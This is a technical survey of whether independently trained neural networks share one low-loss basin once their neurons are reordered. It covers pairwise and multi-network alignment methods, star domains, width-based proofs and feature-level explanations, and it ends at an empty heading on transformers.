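On CIFAR-10, reordering neurons and renormalising activations removes nearly all of the loss barrier between two wide networks. But a deep ensemble of five networks has ten pairs, and the five share a basin only if a single choice of neuron order for each network removes all ten barriers.

Straight, zero-loss paths can connect network A to both B and C even when no such path connects B to C. This can happen even in a network with one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no nonlinear function. With an incoming weight $u$ and an outgoing weight $v$, the network computes $uvx$. Suppose the task is to output 0 for every input, and the inputs have a mean square of 1, so the squared-error loss is $u^2v^2$. The loss is 0 whenever $u$ or $v$ is 0, so the perfect solutions form a cross centred on $A=(0,0)$, which also contains $B=(2,0)$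 and $C=(0,2)$. The loss stays at 0 on the straight lines from A to B and from A to C, but it is 1 at $(1,1)$, the midpoint of B and C. Reordering neurons can't remove this barrier because there is only one hidden neuron.

In networks with more neurons, the best orders for different pairs of networks can also conflict. Take three networks, A, B and C, each with two inputs and two hidden neurons, and describe each neuron by the direction of its incoming weights. A's neurons point to 0° and 180°, B's to 60° and 240°, and C's to 120° and 300°. Suppose two networks connect if their matched neurons are 60° apart, but not if they are 120° apart. Every pair then has a good matching. But suppose we follow A's neuron at 0° to its partner in B (60°), then to that neuron's partner in C (120°), and then back to A. We arrive at 180°, which is A's other neuron. If each network has to keep a single order,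 at least one pair stays badly matched.

### Weak, strong and simultaneous connectivity

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* distinguishes three claims that earlier work had conflated. Here, $P[B]$ denotes network B after a reordering $P$ of its neurons.

- *Weak connectivity*: for any two networks A and B in a set, there is a reordering $Q(A,B)$, chosen for that pair, that leaves no barrier between $A$ and $Q(A,B)[B]$.
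- *Strong connectivity*: every network in the set has one reordering of its own, and there is no barrier between $Q(A)[A]$ and $Q(B)[B]$ for any pair.
- *Simultaneous weak connectivity*: this applies to sequences of networks, such as the copies saved during two training runs. A single reordering $Q$ leaves no barrier between $A_t$ and $Q[B_t]$ at any step $t$.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. Applying the same reordering to two networks reorders every network on the line between them in the same way, so the barrier stays the same. If $Q(A)[A]$ and $Q(B)[B]$ are connected, we can therefore apply $Q(A)^{-1}$ to both, which leaves A connected to $Q(A)^{-1}Q(B)[B]$. The converse fails, since the three networks in the 60° example are weakly but not strongly connected. The two definitions are equivalent for a set of two networks, so an experiment on a single pair cannot distinguish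 them.

Simultaneous weak connectivity implies weak connectivity at each training step. It doesn't imply strong connectivity, because it only compares two runs at a time. Strong connectivity between finished networks doesn't imply simultaneous weak connectivity, because it puts no condition on the earlier steps.

The researchers point out that even strong connectivity does not guarantee a convex basin, because it only covers the lines between pairs of networks. If we add another layer with one neuron to the first example, the network computes $uvwx$ and the loss is $u^2v^2w^2$. The networks $(3,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ all have zero loss, and so does every point on the line between any two of them, because at least one weight is 0 there. But the average of all three is $(1,1,1)$, where the loss is 1. Averaging an ensemble therefore requires *joint connectivity*, which means low loss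 at all weighted averages of three or more networks.

### What the 2021 conjecture requires

The formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues requires much more than the weak connectivity that people often quote it as claiming. In $B(P(\theta_1,Q(\theta_1)),\theta_2)\approx 0$, the reordering depends on $\theta_1$ alone, yet the reordered $\theta_1$ must connect to every solution $\theta_2$ in the set $S$, with $\theta_2$ left in its own order. Since $\theta_2$ can be $\theta_1$ itself, the reordered $\theta_1$ must also connect to the original $\theta_1$. Two straight lines that meet at the reordered $\theta_1$ would therefore join the original $\theta_1$ to any other solution.

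Suppose $S$ also contains every shuffled copy of its members. This is a natural assumption because training is equally likely to produce any neuron order. The formal conjecture then implies strong connectivity, since the reordered networks are also in $S$. It also implies that there is no barrier between any two shuffled copies of $\theta_1$, because one copy would have to connect to all the others, and the barrier between two copies depends only on how their orders differ. This looks false, because Entezari and colleagues measured barriers between such copies and found that the midpoint performed at about chance for VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

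They probably meant strong connectivity, which is what their diagram shows. Their theorem about random networks proves only weak connectivity, because the proof chooses a separate reordering for each pair. The experiments that followed also tested pairs.

Extremely wide networks may still share one basin without any reordering of their neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* averaged independently trained networks without reordering them. On CIFAR-10, the averaged network was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the originals for VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width, and 2.7 points less accurate for ResNet-20 at 32 times. Reordering the neurons by weight matching before averaging gave larger gaps of 7.0 and 5.1 points. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging also left accuracy high.

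If random shuffles do no harm, all the shuffled copies of a solution are in the same basin, and there is no need to choose an order. This differs from the "one basin" of the conjecture, because the networks share it without having similar neurons in corresponding places. The loss barrier also comes close to zero only after the outputs are rescaled. Reorderings chosen to minimise interference give the same kind of connectivity in narrower networks. Ito and colleagues found that, with these reorderings, the rescaled loss stayed low throughout the triangle whose corners are the two networks and the sum of their weights.

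### One reordering for a whole training run

The evidence for simultaneous weak connectivity comes from the VGG-16 experiment in which a reordering found at the end of training also worked for earlier copies from the same two runs. The same researchers tested the reordering on networks that weren't used to find it. They copied each of the two original networks, A and B, partway through training and trained the copies to the end with new batch orders. Copies made after about five epochs stayed linearly connected to other copies of the same network. For these copies, the reordering found for A and B also aligned a copy of A with a copy of B, so it seems to align the regions around the two networks, not just two particular points.

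It also carries over to pruning. The researchers repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of A's remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training and retrained the network. They then removed the weights in the same positions from the reordered B and retrained it in the same way. B kept its full accuracy for up to 12 rounds of pruning, which left only about 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, removing the weights in these positions lowered B's accuracy at every level of pruning.

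These results suggest that a successful reordering is unlikely to be a coincidence of two final weight vectors. But the remaining barrier of 3 to 8 points exceeds the 2-point threshold of Frankle and colleagues, and the researchers describe such networks only as "essentially" connected. Every test here also uses just two independent starting points, so none provides evidence about strong connectivity.

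### Aligning two networks through a third

To look for strong connectivity, the researchers trained three networks, A, B and C, reordered the neurons of A and B to align each with C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it remained much higher than when they aligned A directly with B. Aligning both networks with C therefore didn't put A and B in one basin.

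An imperfect match with C should cause some loss. Suppose the neurons of A and B each have a correlation of 0.4 with their partners in C, the typical value *REPAIR* gives for aligned neurons. If A's and B's neurons have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is only $0.4^2 = 0.16$. In the first layer, the midpoint of A and B then keeps 58% of the variance, compared with 70% after direct alignment. Better matches with C would reduce this difference, so the indirect barrier should fall if wider networks match more closely.

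The test can't refute strong connectivity, because it uses a single order for each network, chosen only to suit C, while strong connectivity requires only that some set of orders works. The researchers conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks.

Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023), in *Mode Combinability*, got a positive result with very wide networks. They used weight matching to align two ResNet-20 networks with a third, all with layer normalisation and trained on CIFAR-10, and found high accuracy and low loss on the line between the two aligned networks. They then tested weighted averages of all three networks at 40 times the standard width. Every average scored above 91% on the test set, and the best one combined all three networks and was more accurate than any of them. At other widths from 10 to 40 times the standard, the best average often combined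 only two networks.

This is direct evidence of joint connectivity, but only for small groups of extremely wide networks. It doesn't conflict with the high indirect barriers in the earlier test, because those barriers were already falling as the networks got wider.

Csiszárik and colleagues also mixed two aligned networks by giving every weight its own random proportion between 0 and 1. At 32 times the standard width, the worst mixture sampled was 1.2 points less accurate than the originals. With so many weights, such a mixture is roughly the midpoint plus many small independent errors, so this result mainly shows that small random changes to the midpoint do little harm. When they always took whichever of the two weights was closer to zero, the network performed badly. The region of low loss is therefore much wider than the line between two networks, but it doesn't include every way of combining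 their weights.

Whether alignment carries over to a third network also depends on how the matching works. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) compares weight matching with a search that directly minimises the loss at the midpoint between two networks. For ResNet-20 pairs on CIFAR-10, the loss barriers at the midpoint were similar, at 0.17 with weight matching and 0.12 with the search. But weight matching brought the two weight vectors about 7% closer together, while the search left the distance unchanged.

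They then aligned B and C separately with A. The barrier between B and C was lower with weight matching than with the loss-based search, and accuracy was more even in the region around the three networks. Ito and colleagues attribute this to the directions in which each layer's weights stretch their input the most. Weight matching lines up these directions in B and C with those in A, and therefore partly with each other. The loss-based search finds an order of neurons that happens to work for one pair but lines up almost none of these directions. An alignment can therefore give a low barrier between two networks and still be useless for a third.

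### Matching around a cycle

Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, in *C2M3* (2024), measured how much separate pairwise matchings can conflict. They matched three networks two at a time with the weight matching algorithm from Git Re-Basin, then applied the reorderings from A to B, B to C and C to A in turn. If the matchings agreed, every neuron would return to its original place. Instead, A's weights ended up a distance of 41.07 from where they started, B's 41.18 and C's 41.19. The returned copy of A computes the same function as the original, but it was in a different basin, with a barrier on the line between them. Even with only two networks, the reordering found from A to B isn't generally the inverse of the one found from B to A.

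Their method, C2M3, gives each network one reordering into a common order, which they call the universe. If $P_A$, $P_B$ and $P_C$ lead from the common order to the networks' own orders, then B's neurons are matched to A's by $P_AP_B^\top$. A round trip gives

$$(P_AP_C^\top)(P_CP_B^\top)(P_BP_A^\top) = I$$

because each $P^\top P$ in the middle is the identity matrix. The round-trip error is therefore exactly zero, whatever the networks are.

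That zero follows from the method and is not evidence of a shared basin. Aligning every network with A would also make all round trips consistent, as in the three-network test, and could still leave a high barrier between B and C. C2M3, by contrast, uses no single network as the reference. It chooses all the neuron orders together to maximise the total similarity of the weights over all pairs. It also updates all layers at once with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, so the result does not depend on a layer-by-layer update order. In pairwise merging, changing that order altered the accuracy of Git Re-Basin's midpoint by up to 10%.

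The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of a single network made by averaging five independently trained ones. MergeMany, the earlier method by Ainsworth and colleagues, repeatedly aligns a network with the average of the others. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

| Networks and data | MergeMany | MergeMany with REPAIR | C2M3 | C2M3 with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, EMNIST | 86 | 86 | 87 | 87 |
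| ResNet, double width, EMNIST | 3 | 3 | 27 | 60 |
| ResNet, double width, CIFAR-10 | 37 | 50 | 40 | 69 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57 | 11 | 62 |
| ResNet, 4 times width, CIFAR-100 | 28 | 22 | 30 | 46 |
| ResNet, 16 times width, CIFAR-100 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 49 |

C2M3 is better almost everywhere, but most of its advantage appears only after renormalisation. The weights of five double-width ResNet20 networks help to explain why. Putting their neurons in a common order raised the cosine similarity between two of the networks from about 0.12 to 0.31. The formula for the variance of an average also applies to squared lengths, with cosine similarity in place of correlation, so the average of the five has 0.45 of a single network's squared length, compared with 0.30 before the reordering. Averaging still shrinks the weights a great deal because the aligned networks remain mostly different from one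 another.

Crisostomi and colleagues describe networks in the common order as lying in the same basin. Their plots for three networks look consistent with this, but their accuracies for five don't support it. The average of the five scores 69% on CIFAR-10, while a single ResNet-20 of standard width scores about 93%, so the five are far from jointly connected. At these widths, the members of a deep ensemble can remain unconnected even after a consistent reordering.

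### Choosing all the orders from the loss

The loss-based search failed on third networks because its objective included only two. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, showed that existing pairwise methods can fail to bring several networks into one convex basin. They then extended the straight-through estimator to any number of networks, in a method called STE-MM. With this method, the average of all the networks had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all the reordered pairs were also small.

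They also measured how sharply the loss curves upwards around the average, using the trace of the Hessian matrix, which sums the curvature over every direction in weight space. The trace fell as they merged more networks, as one would expect if the networks surrounded a broad, flat region and their average lay near its middle.

This is the best evidence so far that more than two networks can share a basin. The barriers between all pairs are small with one order per network, as strong connectivity requires, and the low loss at the networks' average rules out the case where loss is low along the lines between pairs but high in the middle. Choosing the orders by their loss limits what we can infer about the networks' features, since a low loss doesn't require similar neurons to be paired. The method also optimises over a finite group of networks, so it can't show that a network trained from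 a new seed would join the same basin without changing the other orders.

### One solution in the middle

Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, propose a weaker claim for networks that are too narrow for the original conjecture. A *star domain* is a set with at least one point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. The cross in the first example is a star domain with A at its centre. In a convex set, every point has this property.

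The star domain conjecture is that if solutions form a convex set, after reordering, above some width $h$, then they form a star domain above some smaller width $\alpha h$, with $\alpha<1$. A straight line would connect one central solution, the *star model*, to every other solution once the other solution's neurons were reordered. Two straight lines through the star model would then connect any two solutions. The curved-path results of 2018 were weaker, because each pair had its own path.

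Sonthalia and colleagues call the 2021 claim the convexity conjecture, but they state it for one pair of networks at a time, which is only weak connectivity. Under weak connectivity, every network is a possible centre, because each of the others can be connected to it by reordering neurons. The star-domain conjecture requires only one such centre, so it can hold even if weak connectivity fails.

Their algorithm, Starlight, trains a candidate for the centre:

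1. Train a group of ordinary networks from different seeds, then start a new network $\theta$.
2. At the beginning of each epoch, reorder every ordinary network to match $\theta$ by weight matching.
3. For each batch, pick one of these networks and a random position on the line from $\theta$ to it. Compute the loss there and update $\theta$ to lower it.

This resembles how Garipov and colleagues trained the bend in their path, except that one bend must now connect many endpoints. With 50 ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Starlight found a network with essentially no barrier to any of them. Connecting to networks that the algorithm never used is a harder test. The table gives the loss barriers on the training set.

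| Data | Network | Between two ordinary networks | Between the star model and an unused network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 4.63 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 2.91 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 6.92 | 3.74 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 5.95 | 2.79 |

The barriers to unused networks are consistently lower, but only the first is close to zero. A CIFAR-10 classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so a barrier of 1.73 is a severe failure. On ImageNet, the star model isn't a very good solution, with a training loss of 1.38 compared with 0.71 for an ordinary network.

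Part of the improvement may also be due simply to distance. A network near the middle of many aligned solutions is closer to each of them than they are to one another, and shorter lines tend to have lower barriers even when the region isn't a star domain. This would explain why barriers drop, though perhaps not why they drop roughly fivefold for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that many of the barriers are well above zero, and they suggest that more source networks or better matching would lower them. Their results offer some support for this, since the barrier to unused networks fell steadily as they increased the number of source networks from 2 to 50, and it hadn't levelled off when they ran out of computing power. Wider networks also had lower barriers. For residual networks at 8 times the standard width, the barrier was about 0.004 with the star model and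 only about 0.012 between two ordinary networks, so the star model makes little difference where alignment already works.

If solutions form a star domain, "one basin" would mean a region with a shared centre and separate arms. Averaging any member of a deep ensemble with the star model would give a good network, but averaging the members with each other could still fail.

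## Why alignment works: width, training and theory

Most of the successful alignments so far needed very wide networks. The usual explanation generalises the idea behind the 2021 theorem. If the neurons of both networks behave like independent draws from one probability distribution, a wide layer contains a near-match for almost every neuron in the other network, and averaging the weights of each pair barely changes what the neurons compute.

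The width needed depends on how many dimensions the neurons spread over. A neuron with $n$ incoming weights is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the region within a distance $r$ of it has a volume proportional to $r^n$. If $m$ neurons are scattered evenly, the nearest neighbour is therefore roughly $m^{-1/n}$ away. Halving this distance takes $2^n$ times as many neurons, which is 8 times for $n = 3$ and about a million times for $n = 20$.

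### Proofs from optimal transport

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* measures the mismatch between two layers by their Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that B's neurons would have to move to land on A's. When both layers have the same number of neurons, a one-to-one pairing achieves this minimum, so computing the distance also gives the best reordering.

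The researchers' first theorem covers trained networks with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, whose output is the average

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Each of the $N$ neurons contributes only $1/N$ of the output and influences the others only through that output. As $N$ grows and the training steps shrink, the neurons therefore evolve almost independently, which physicists call a mean-field limit. Two runs that start from the same distribution and train for the same time end up with neurons from the same distribution. With high probability, the neurons of one network can then be reordered so that, at every point on the line between the two sets of weights, the output almost equals the corresponding average of the two networks' outputs. The 2021 theorem covered only random weights. The new proof needs step sizes that are small enough for the chosen width. It also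 needs a bounded nonlinear function, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers say that a weaker condition would do.

For deep networks, they assume that the neurons in each layer are independent. This is true of random starting weights, but they leave open whether it stays true during training. With normally distributed weights, the width that layer $\ell$ needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ is roughly

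$$\tilde m_\ell \approx \Big(\frac{T_\ell}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\tilde m_{\ell-1}}$$

where $T_\ell$ is a constant. The width of each layer becomes the exponent for the next. If the bracket equals 10 and there are five inputs, the first hidden layer needs about $10^5$ neurons and the second about $10^{100000}$.

Even with one hidden layer, the guarantee is useless in practice. For MNIST's 784 pixels, halving the error takes $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, times as many neurons. This is far fewer than the $10^{473}$ from the 2021 theorem, but still too many to build. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the researchers also show that if the weights spread over all $n$ dimensions, the squared mismatch can't shrink faster than $m^{-2/n}$. This limits how closely neurons can match, but the barrier could still be low for some other reason. If the barrier is low because neurons nearly match,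 trained neurons must occupy far fewer dimensions than they have weights.

If a layer's weights lie close to a $k$-dimensional subspace, $k$ replaces the previous layer's width in the exponent, up to some very large width. With one further assumption, $k$ can stay fixed from layer to layer, and the explosion with depth disappears.

The researchers checked this on MNIST using MLPs with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They estimated the number of dimensions from a covariance matrix $S$ as $\mathrm{tr}(S)^2/\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$, which equals 100 if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. As they varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1, barriers were generally higher when the estimated number of dimensions was higher. The pattern was weaker at the highest rate, and the results with the optimiser Adam were too unclear to report.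 This supports the theory only modestly, because the learning rate could also affect the barrier in other ways.

They also changed weight matching to count a difference between two neurons' weights only to the extent that it changes the neurons' pre-activations on real data. This version consistently beat ordinary weight matching, as one would expect if only the directions that the data occupy matter.

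### When neurons come in a few types

Zhan and colleagues analyse a case where training concentrates the neurons as much as possible. A fixed "teacher" network with $M$ neurons supplies the correct outputs, and a "student" with $m$ neurons learns to reproduce them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x) \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^M \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)$$

Each teacher neuron depends on one coordinate of the input, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and only the incoming weights $w_i$ are trainable. If $m \ge M$, every neuron in a zero-loss student either depends on only one of the teacher's coordinates or has zero weights, and the neurons' weights on each of those coordinates add up to 1. So a neuron can be described by its type (which coordinate it depends on) and its strength (its weight on that coordinate), however many input coordinates there are.

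If two students have the same number of neurons of each type, we can match their neurons by type, and every network on the line between the students then also has zero loss. Barriers come from neurons without a partner of their own type. For example, averaging the weights of a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}\big)$, but the average of their outputs is $\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the averaged neuron outputs 0, while the average of the two outputs is ½.

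Zhan and colleagues assume that every type gets one neuron and that the other $m-M$ neurons are assigned to types at random. The expected share of neurons with a partner of the same type is then

$$T = 1-\frac{M}{2m}\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of extra neurons of one type in the two students. When $m = M$, there are no extra neurons and everything matches. As the students get wider, their extra neurons often have different types, and at $m = 2M$ only about 74% of the neurons have a partner if $M$ is large. Their theorem puts the minimum at exactly this width. Evaluating the formula numerically puts it nearer $2.3M$, but the curve is almost flat there.

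In much wider students, the random counts even out and the matched share rises towards 1. The unmatched neurons also matter less, because each has a smaller part of the total weight on each coordinate, which is still 1, and because the matching procedure pairs the strongest neurons first. The barrier therefore falls as $O(m^{-1/2})$ if the matched share is about the same for every type. Halving this bound takes four times as many neurons, regardless of the number of inputs.

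If the student has fewer neurons than the teacher, two students often learn different parts of the teacher, and no reordering of their neurons can make them match. The barrier therefore falls as $m$ approaches $M$, rises to a peak at around $m = 2M$, then falls again. In simulations with six teacher neurons, the peak was at $2M$ both for students trained by SGD and for solutions drawn at random. The barrier also peaked in four-layer MLPs trained on MNIST, at about 25 neurons per layer, where reordering hardly reduced it.

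This plausibly explains the hump that Entezari and colleagues found when they widened their networks. It's hard to test more precisely on real data, because nobody knows how many teacher neurons MNIST corresponds to.

### From similar neurons to averaged features

Near-matches can't be the whole explanation, because in practice aligned neurons are not very similar. Their correlation is typically 0.4, and Ito and colleagues found that weight matching brings the two weight vectors only slightly closer together (about 7% in one case). *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that doesn't need close matches.

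They looked at a layer's features, meaning its list of activations for a given input. Two networks have *layerwise linear feature connectivity* if, at every layer $\ell$ and every position $\alpha$ on the line between them,

$$c\,f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) = \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

for some positive number $c$. Averaging the weights then has the same effect as averaging the features, apart from their scale.

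Zhou and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with MLPs, VGG-16 and residual networks. Some pairs of networks had shared the early part of training. Others were trained independently and then aligned, and the residual networks in these pairs were 32 times the standard width. Whenever a pair was linearly connected, the two sides of the equation pointed in almost the same direction in nearly every layer. The endpoints' features clearly differed, so identical features can't explain this result. Independent networks failed the test without alignment.

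A short calculation shows what this requires. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the features that enter a layer, and suppose the interpolated network has already averaged them correctly. Its next set of pre-activations is

$$\big(\alpha W_A+(1-\alpha)W_B\big)\big(\alpha H_A+(1-\alpha)H_B\big)$$
$$= \alpha W_AH_A+(1-\alpha)W_BH_B-\alpha(1-\alpha)(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)$$

The first two terms are the desired average, so the error is the last term. Zhou and colleagues call the condition that $(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)=0$ *commutativity*. The ReLU of the average must also equal the average of the ReLUs, which holds exactly when each pair of matched neurons has pre-activations of the same sign. Zhou and colleagues proved that the two conditions together imply layerwise connectivity with $c=1$, and found that both nearly held in their connected networks.

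Weight matching is meant to reduce the first factor of the error, and activation matching the second. But the product can be close to zero even if both factors are large, as long as the weights differ only in directions where the features don't. In the connected networks, the product was negligible compared with the differences in either the weights or the features. This may be why weight matching works so well even though it barely reduces the distance between the weights.

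If the property holds at the output, the interpolated network makes the same predictions as averaging the endpoints' scores. If each endpoint misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the images, the interpolated network misclassifies at most a fraction $2\epsilon$, because the averaged scores favour the right label wherever both endpoints are right. This bound is rather loose, as it allows a 5-point barrier between two networks with 5% error.

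The number $c$ also matters for renormalisation. If $c$ were 1 in every layer, the midpoint's features would be the exact average of the endpoints' features. The variance lost at each layer would then depend only on how well that layer's neurons correlate, and the losses could not build up with depth. The severe collapse that *REPAIR* measured therefore means the midpoint's features had at least shrunk, even where they still had the right direction.

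This account describes connected networks in more detail than the barrier does, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks that satisfy commutativity once their neurons are reordered.

### How much depends on training

Two perfect solutions of the same architecture can have a huge barrier between them, even if they differ only in how the weights of a single ReLU neuron are scaled. Incoming and outgoing weights of 10 and 0.1 compute the same function as 0.1 and 10, but averaging them makes the output about 25.5 times as large. Replacing 10 with a larger number, and 0.1 with its reciprocal, makes the barrier as high as we like, and reordering can't remove it when there is only one hidden neuron. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make barriers in multi-layer networks arbitrarily large and, under further assumptions, that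 reordering neurons doesn't prevent this. The researchers suggest that such barriers rarely show up in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of solutions.

Alignment fails for a different reason on the hand-built pair from Ainsworth and colleagues. The two networks test the same two conditions in opposite layers, and a reordering can only move neurons within a layer. Benzing, Schug and colleagues point out that this is a small network on artificial data. The example shows that unconnectable solutions exist, but not how common they are. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that connectivity comes from the training procedure rather than the architecture, but do not explain how.

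They also followed MLPs through training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Early in training, they couldn't find a reordering that connected two runs, and the barrier after matching disappeared only gradually. The near-match proofs don't easily explain this, because they need independent neurons and independence is guaranteed only at the start. Matching probably improves because training concentrates the neurons in fewer directions, whereas random starting weights spread over every dimension, which makes close matches very rare at practical widths.

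*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (Benzing, Schug and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this. The researchers trained pairs of fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, matched their activations, and applied the resulting reordering of neurons to the original, untrained weights. The average of the two untrained networks classified images well above chance, although neither network could alone. For networks with one hidden layer, averaging more than two improved the result further. Benzing and colleagues conclude that such networks are in the same valley from the start, up to a reordering of their neurons.

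The two results are compatible because the reorderings came from different information. Ainsworth and colleagues matched the networks as they were early in training, while the reordering in the other experiment came from networks that had already learned the task. Choosing an order for 2,048 neurons can encode up to about 19,600 bits, so the reordering may contain part of what the networks learned. Benzing and colleagues also found reorderings that worked about as well without training the networks, but the method used the gradient of the loss, and so the labels. The experiment shows that a good order exists at the start, but it's weaker evidence that the untrained networks share a basin in any useful sense, since both perform at chance.

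A neuron reordering that aligns two networks late in training often works for their earlier checkpoints too. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* reports this for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which suggests that neurons take on their eventual roles fairly early.

In the convolutional networks that Benzing and colleagues tested, by contrast, averages of untrained weights did no better than chance, and after training a barrier remained in most settings, even for wide networks. Raising the learning rate close to the point where training becomes unstable made the barrier higher. Benzing and colleagues think SGD finds truly different valleys at these rates. However, they averaged the networks before *REPAIR* was published, so some of these barriers may be due to variance collapse.

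The effect of the learning rate depends on the setting. High rates raised the barriers between these convolutional networks, but Ainsworth and colleagues couldn't align MNIST MLPs trained by SGD when the learning rate was too low. In the teacher–student setting, high rates helped because they left some neurons with zero weights, and such a neuron can be paired with any other without causing a barrier.

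### Wide networks that need no reordering

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* challenges the role of neuron order most directly, because its networks could be averaged with their neurons in any order. The table gives the loss barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs of networks. The residual networks were 32 times the standard width and the others 16 times.

| Network and data | No reordering | Weight matching |
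|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.013 ± 0.004 | −0.003 ± 0.003 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 0.056 ± 0.014 | 0.155 ± 0.111 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.066 ± 0.054 | 0.177 ± 0.039 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 ± 0.051 | 0.173 ± 0.099 |

The barriers are this low only because the researchers rescaled the outputs, with a constant fitted on 20% of the test set, before measuring the loss on the other 80%.

The explanation is almost the opposite of commutativity. In these networks, the interference terms $W_AH_B$ and $W_BH_A$ are both close to zero. The product $(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)$ is then about $W_AH_A+W_BH_B$, which is as large as the signal itself. The researchers confirmed that commutativity fails here. Instead, they propose that the features of the interpolated network are

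$$f_\ell = \alpha^\ell f_\ell^A+(1-\alpha)^\ell f_\ell^B$$

with weights that shrink exponentially with depth. This still gives the predictions of an ensemble, but one that shifts abruptly from one endpoint to the other. In an 11-layer network with $\alpha = 0.4$, the two shares of the output are in the ratio $(0.4/0.6)^{11}$, so A contributes only about 1%. Much of the line therefore consists of networks that behave like one endpoint alone, and the two contribute comparable amounts only near the middle.

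The signals must also pass through the ReLUs without interfering with each other. For two independent random vectors with many entries, applying ReLU before adding them and applying it afterwards provably give results with a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The similarity was even higher in the trained networks, because most of their neurons were nearly inactive and the active ones in A and B rarely coincided.

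This requires strong weight decay. Most experiments used a coefficient of 0.003. With 0.0001, the merged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers, and both conditions failed. The researchers attribute this to the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in which a layer can respond. Strong weight decay and extra width both keep the rank low relative to the width, which leaves room for two networks to operate side by side.

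This is an alternative to the symmetry explanation for extremely wide, strongly regularised networks. Width may have helped in earlier alignment experiments partly for reasons unrelated to finding a better order for the neurons. But this alternative doesn't explain why reordering helps so much at more modest widths, where plain averaging fails.

### Neurons with fixed roles

Lim and colleagues used fixed weights to remove the permutation symmetry from their networks. These networks often connected without alignment, which supports the symmetry explanation. Other designs with no exact symmetry worked less well. Bürgin and colleagues explain the difference through *neuron identifiability*, meaning that independent runs consistently assign the same feature to the same neuron.

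They ask how large a neuron's trainable weights must be for it to compute a given feature on the inputs it actually receives. Suppose an image has two pixels and $x_2 = 0.1x_1$ in every example. Neuron 1 has a trainable weight only on $x_1$, and neuron 2 only on $x_2$. Both can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, but neuron 1 needs a weight of 1 and neuron 2 a weight of 10. Weight decay penalises the square of a weight, so the penalty is 100 times as large for neuron 2, and neuron 1 should usually be the one that learns the feature. If instead $x_2 = x_1$, the penalties are equal, and two runs may learn the feature in different neurons even though the architecture has no symmetry.

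In general, if the inputs lie in a flat subspace, the cost for neuron $i$ to compute the feature with coefficients $a$ is

$$\sqrt{(a-v_i)^\top S_i^{\dagger}\,(a-v_i)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the effect of the neuron's fixed weights on those inputs, and $S_i$ describes how strongly its trainable weights can act in each direction. The dagger denotes a generalised inverse, so weak directions carry a larger penalty. The penalty is small when the neuron's fixed weights already come close to computing the feature.

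This may explain why Lim and colleagues needed fixed weights much larger than the trained ones. Large fixed weights put the $v_i$ far apart, which increases the penalty for moving a feature to another neuron. Small ones technically break the symmetry, but the penalty is almost the same whichever neuron holds the feature. Bürgin and colleagues analyse one layer at a time and assume that training favours small weights, so they offer a theory of what makes neurons identifiable but do not prove that deep networks will connect.

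Their account refines the symmetry explanation by requiring only that neurons can exchange roles on the actual data and perform them almost as well. Exact symmetry is the extreme case, in which every neuron can compute every feature equally well.

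## Transformers and symmetries beyond neuron order

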